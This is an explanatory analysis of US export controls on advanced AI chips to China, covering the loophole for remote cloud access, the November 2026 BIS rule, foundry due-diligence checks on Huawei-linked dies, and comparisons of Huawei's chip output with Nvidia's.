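The headquarters test applied only to companies that took part in the purchase of a chip. CSET pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese company could still rent access to the same chips from a cloud provider headquartered in the United States or another country not under an arms embargo. For example, if an American provider bought 5,000 H100s for a datacenter in Malaysia, no Chinese company would be a party to the sale, but a Chinese customer could then send its data and programs to the datacenter over the internet and get a trained model back.

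Under BIS's rules, an export requires a shipment or transfer of something, such as hardware, software or controlled technology, and a cloud customer who only runs programs on someone else's chips receives none of these. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud service. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

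BIS knew about the problem and used the October 2023 rule to ask for public comments on cloud providers. CSET expected new restrictions within about a year, but they took three years.

The gap helped American cloud companies. CSET expected the controls to put Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent at a disadvantage against Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the global cloud market, because the Chinese providers could no longer buy the best chips. Chinese AI developers who needed those chips therefore had a reason to rent them from American companies. There was also a security argument for allowing this, since a provider can close a customer's account more easily than anyone can take back a chip that has reached China.

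Megaspeed, a datacenter company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to separate renting from smuggling. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have broken the rules, but selling remote access generally would not have, as long as Megaspeed was entitled to buy the chips.

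### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, a new rule took effect to close the gap. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

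The new rule applies to the delivery of the chips and still does not treat renting as an export. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a datacenter abroad if it knows that the datacenter will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or about 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the limit, compared with 334 B200s.

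Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large system among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as a single system. The license requirement also covers changes of use. A datacenter in Brazil that buys chips for local customers would need a license before later renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company.

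The limit still appears to let a Chinese company rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. The company would have trouble training one large model on chips scattered like this, but it could use them to run finished models for customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says it aims to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models, so it may have accepted such rentals.

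Datacenters in the United States are a larger omission. The rule applies only when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a datacenter there and use it from abroad.

Datacenters that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects the government's limited control over chips that have already left the country. BIS can threaten to block an operator's next shipment, which is a serious threat to a growing company that needs new chips every year but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

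To limit diversion, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Here BIS uses the headquarters test to exempt trusted buyers instead of to impose a license requirement. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

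BIS argues that the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. In its view, if a Chinese company is not allowed to buy 10,000 H200s, it should not be able to rent them across the border either. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster advises them to look closely at the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked datacenters. An operator with sites in several countries may have to keep its Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's to know whether it exceeds the limit.

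The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese-headquartered companies "contestable". This matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions and could now face penalties. Even a leading supporter of the rule, John Moolenaar, described the earlier rentals in terms that favor the operators. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, welcomed the end of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", and using a loophole ordinarily means staying within the law.

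Companies reacted before BIS could have processed many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also describe reports that datacenter operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

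### What a seller cannot check

All these tests depend on what the seller knows. Under US export law, that includes knowing that a violation is likely, and CSET adds that the law treats what one employee knows as known to the whole company. This discourages sellers from ignoring warning signs. It does little to stop a buyer who lies convincingly, for instance by buying through a company in Singapore whose Chinese owner appears in no public register. The November 2026 rule directs exporters and datacenters to look for indirect ownership, but it gives them no power to make a customer show its records.

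After delivery, the seller knows even less. It can confirm that a server reached a building in Malaysia, but someone could move the server the following week. An inspector can count the machines later, but only if BIS has enough inspectors and the local government lets them in. No one has a reliable record of where the chips are, so SemiAnalysis has to estimate smuggling from customs prices and missing datacenters.

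A datacenter operator that rents out chips has to know who ultimately owns each customer and what the customer is doing with the chips. It can't learn either just by confirming where the chips are and who pays the bill. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. But these systems can run on the same chips as language models, so an operator that rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations has no simple way to tell whether the retailer is using half of them to train a language model.

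## Chips made abroad for Chinese designers, and what Chinese firms used instead

A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 can try to design its own chip. But the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so it has to send the design abroad and have the chips shipped back. The third check described in the explainer applies to the foundry that receives the order.

### The design file and the warning sign

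Designers send a finished chip design as a file that describes the shapes on every layer. In October 2022, BIS began to control these files if a company in China or Macau had developed them for a chip above BIS's limits. A year later it extended the control to companies headquartered in any arms-embargoed country. The control covers a file made in Shanghai through the foreign direct product rule, and CSET notes that it applies only if the designer used American design software. The designer almost certainly did, and so needs a license to send the file anywhere in the world. Re-exporting the file from a country in Groups D:1 or D:4 requires another license.

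CSET describes the control as a deterrent for foundries, because a Chinese designer may not worry much about a US penalty but TSMC does. If a Chinese firm sends TSMC a controlled design without a license, TSMC could become part of the violation by making the chip, so it has a reason to question the customer first.

The foundry also has to rely heavily on the answers. The file shows where the transistors and wires go, but a chip's TPP depends on its multiplications per cycle and its clock speed, and foundries have no tool that works this out from the shapes. A foundry knows the area exactly, but without the TPP it can't calculate the performance density either. Performance can also change after the silicon leaves the factory. A packaging company may join two dies into one chip, which roughly doubles the TPP, or the designer may switch off part of a die.

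Transistors are relatively easy to count, so BIS based its new warning sign on them. A foundry must investigate if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's A100 has both, with 54 billion transistors. A phone chip typically has about 20 billion, and the RTX 4090 has 76 billion but uses ordinary graphics memory, so neither meets both conditions. When a design does, the foundry can question the customer or study the product more closely. If doubts remain, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

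CSET concluded that BIS had "likely made it significantly more difficult" for Chinese designers to evade the controls.

### The dies that reached Huawei

By then, large-scale evasion was probably already under way. Huawei had been unable to use TSMC's advanced factories since 2020, when the first Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, after finding that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies in January 2025.

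Estimates of the number of dies vary. Government officials gave a figure of more than 2 million to Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in early 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire puts the number at nearly 3 million over 2023 and 2024. Neither figure comes from a public count.

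Even the lower number, 2 million dies, is enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's stronger chip, which combines two of these dies. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent survive packaging, which leaves 750,000. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models. For that kind of work, the 750,000 chips would match roughly 450,000 H100s.

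Whether the design should have triggered the warning sign depends on its transistor count, which can be estimated from the size of the die. CSIS puts the 910B die at 665.61 square millimeters. The A100, which TSMC also makes with a 7-nanometer process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters, or about 66 million per square millimeter. At that density, Huawei's die would have about 44 billion transistors, below the 50 billion that would trigger the warning. The estimate isn't conclusive, since a density 15 percent higher would put the die over that threshold. A finished 910C, with two dies and HBM, would be far over it, but a foundry that ships bare dies doesn't handle the finished product.

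The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described much the same trick without naming Huawei. Its foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the example of a customer who orders a chip just below the transistor limit and hires another company to package it into something more powerful. BIS also conceded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed its performance limits, and that a contract may forbid a foundry from analyzing its customer's design file.

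CSET's judgment therefore looks too optimistic. TSMC made some of the dies before the warning sign took effect in November 2023, but by McGuire's account it went on making them in 2024. The sign probably did make evasion harder for a designer who wanted a foundry to deliver one large, complete AI chip. It did little to stop a designer who ordered only part of a chip and completed it elsewhere. The volume of dies was also a plainer clue than the transistor count. At CSIS's estimate of 80 dies per wafer, 2 million dies take 25,000 wafers, a lot of very large chips for a company like Sophgo.

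### Controlled unless shown otherwise

In January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof with its foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or below is a controlled datacenter chip. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that chips for other uses are normally exempt from the strictest controls, but an ordinary phone or laptop chip loses that exemption until someone rebuts the presumption.

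There were three ways to do so:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the outset, among them Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also authorized designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, if they had no parent in an arms-embargoed country and supplied information for the foundry's quarterly reports to BIS.
- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
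- **An approved packager's check.** One of 24 packaging and testing companies on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

This is a much better test than the warning sign because it uses facts that the companies can verify. A foundry knows which process it is using. The transistor limit now applies to the finished package, so a customer can't get under it by ordering two dies and joining them later. The weak point is the list of trusted designers. CSIS warns that money could tempt a listed company to order chips for Huawei.

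Authorized designers were supposed to apply for approved status by April 13, 2026. Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications. Designers that apply after that date can keep their authorized status for only 180 days.

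The November 2026 rule on remote access also narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes the change. The foundry's check and the packager's check no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, that the rule identifies as diversion risks. That leaves only the trusted-designer route. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The change will also hurt small, honest designers in Singapore, the kind of company that relied on the transistor count.

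For designers in China, the change appears to affect more than AI chips. The 2025 rule bars companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries from the approved list, so they now seem to have no way to rebut the presumption. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors. Until November, a count that low could have been enough to rebut the presumption, but it now seems that TSMC would need a US license to send a new chip of that kind to China.

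### Stockpiles and weaker chips

CSET expected Chinese companies to depend, at least in the short term, on chips they had already imported and on less advanced ones, and they did. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China in the year to October 31, 2023, though not all of them were AI chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the controls.

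SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. If that is right, five-sixths of their chips, all but the H100s, were models that Nvidia had at some point been free to sell to China. Smuggled and rented chips, which CSET's forecast leaves out, added to the supply.

Huawei also stockpiled, and the US government gave it time to do so. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei needs for its AI chips. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the control covers any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so it moves more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.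 BIS set the limit low enough to cover every stack then in production.

Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, four months before the rule. CSIS compares this to debating whether to launch a surprise attack and then "attacking without the surprise". Industry sources told CSIS that by the time the rule took effect, Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung.

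The control still seems to have worked, but after a delay. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Huawei's output

CSET also expected more pressure to replace American chips with Chinese ones. That pressure exists, but some of it predates the October 2023 rule, so it's hard to say how much the rule caused. Before 2020, the Chinese Communist Party had ordered government agencies to remove foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to sell them its own AI chips. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward a goal of over 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

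Huawei's main supplier is SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, which cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its best chips. CSIS's sources said that only about 20 percent of the 910B dies on each SMIC wafer (16 out of 80) worked fully. The *Financial Times* reported 40 percent, which those sources disputed.

SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At a 20 percent yield, that would be 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs if SMIC made nothing else, which CSIS thought unlikely. Estimates of actual output were far lower. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in the whole of 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire raises the possibility that some or even most of those may have contained TSMC's dies, because the chips on Huawei's roadmap for 2026 have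 a lower TPP than the 910C, which is odd for a company whose manufacturing is improving.

McGuire combined the two companies' roadmaps with estimates of how many chips they would make. His high case for Huawei is double his median case, which already uses the top of the published range.

| Year | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's AI chips, median to high case | Huawei's total computing power relative to Nvidia's |
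|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 to 800,000 | Under 3% to 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million to 2 million | About 2% to 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million to 4 million | 1% to 2% |

In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia but only 2 percent as much computing power. This is because Nvidia's best chip would by then have 17 times the TPP of Huawei's best, up from about five times in late 2025. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts by someone who wants to keep the controls, but he was generous in estimating how many chips Huawei would make, and even doubling or tripling its output would leave it far behind Nvidia.

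The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger is one of China's largest AI datacenters. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of chips, and Huawei's best chips do less work per unit of energy than Nvidia's.

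### Chinese cloud companies

CSET's third forecast was a handicap for Chinese cloud companies abroad, and the evidence for it is mostly about spending. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI datacenters as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. He found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a datacenter outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

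McGuire blames the shortage of chips, which is probably the main reason, but Chinese companies also used some of their chips badly. An analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which CSIS calls high-quality, attributed China's shortage of computing power more to practical problems than to an absolute lack of chips. The country had many idle small and medium-sized datacenters instead of a few large ones working at full capacity. Buyers left Huawei's chips idle most often because too few AI models could run on them.

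### Whether the controls hold China back

Some of the best evidence that the controls hold Chinese firms back comes from DeepSeek. In July 2024, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. An executive explaining why rivals are ahead has an incentive to blame the chips. But DeepSeek still named computing power as its main constraint in a technical paper in December 2025, after it had become famous for building models with relatively little.

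DeepSeek's fame is the basis for the opposing argument, that better methods can overcome the effects of the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. American companies were spending far more on comparable models. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation".

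The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it or the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion. V3 is weak evidence against the October 2023 rule because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia sold to China legally until that rule took effect. CSIS adds that AI companies everywhere were already working on efficiency, and that DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips.

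The efficiency argument still applies to how long the controls can keep a capability out of China. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power can match the rival's current model in about two years, though the rival will have a better model by then. CSIS thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very strict controls.

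Others argue that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency by removing Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. More customers give SMIC more practice, which raises its yields, and give programmers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips. There are signs of this. In early 2025, DeepSeek reportedly judged Huawei's software to be years away from being a workable alternative to Nvidia's. In December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, the company said Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving users is easier than training a model, but it accounts for a growing share of chip demand.

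Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway, and that selling China Nvidia chips would mainly have strengthened Chinese AI in the meantime. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He also thought Beijing's earlier refusal to let in the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

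Later events have weakened that last point. The US did offer better chips, but the Chinese government still held up the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Their combined TPP is about 9.5 billion. By Huawei's specifications, the million chips in McGuire's median case for 2026 would total about 10.4 billion. If both estimates are roughly right, the Chinese government was keeping out almost as much computing power as Huawei could make in a year, and US controls cannot explain that part of the shortage.
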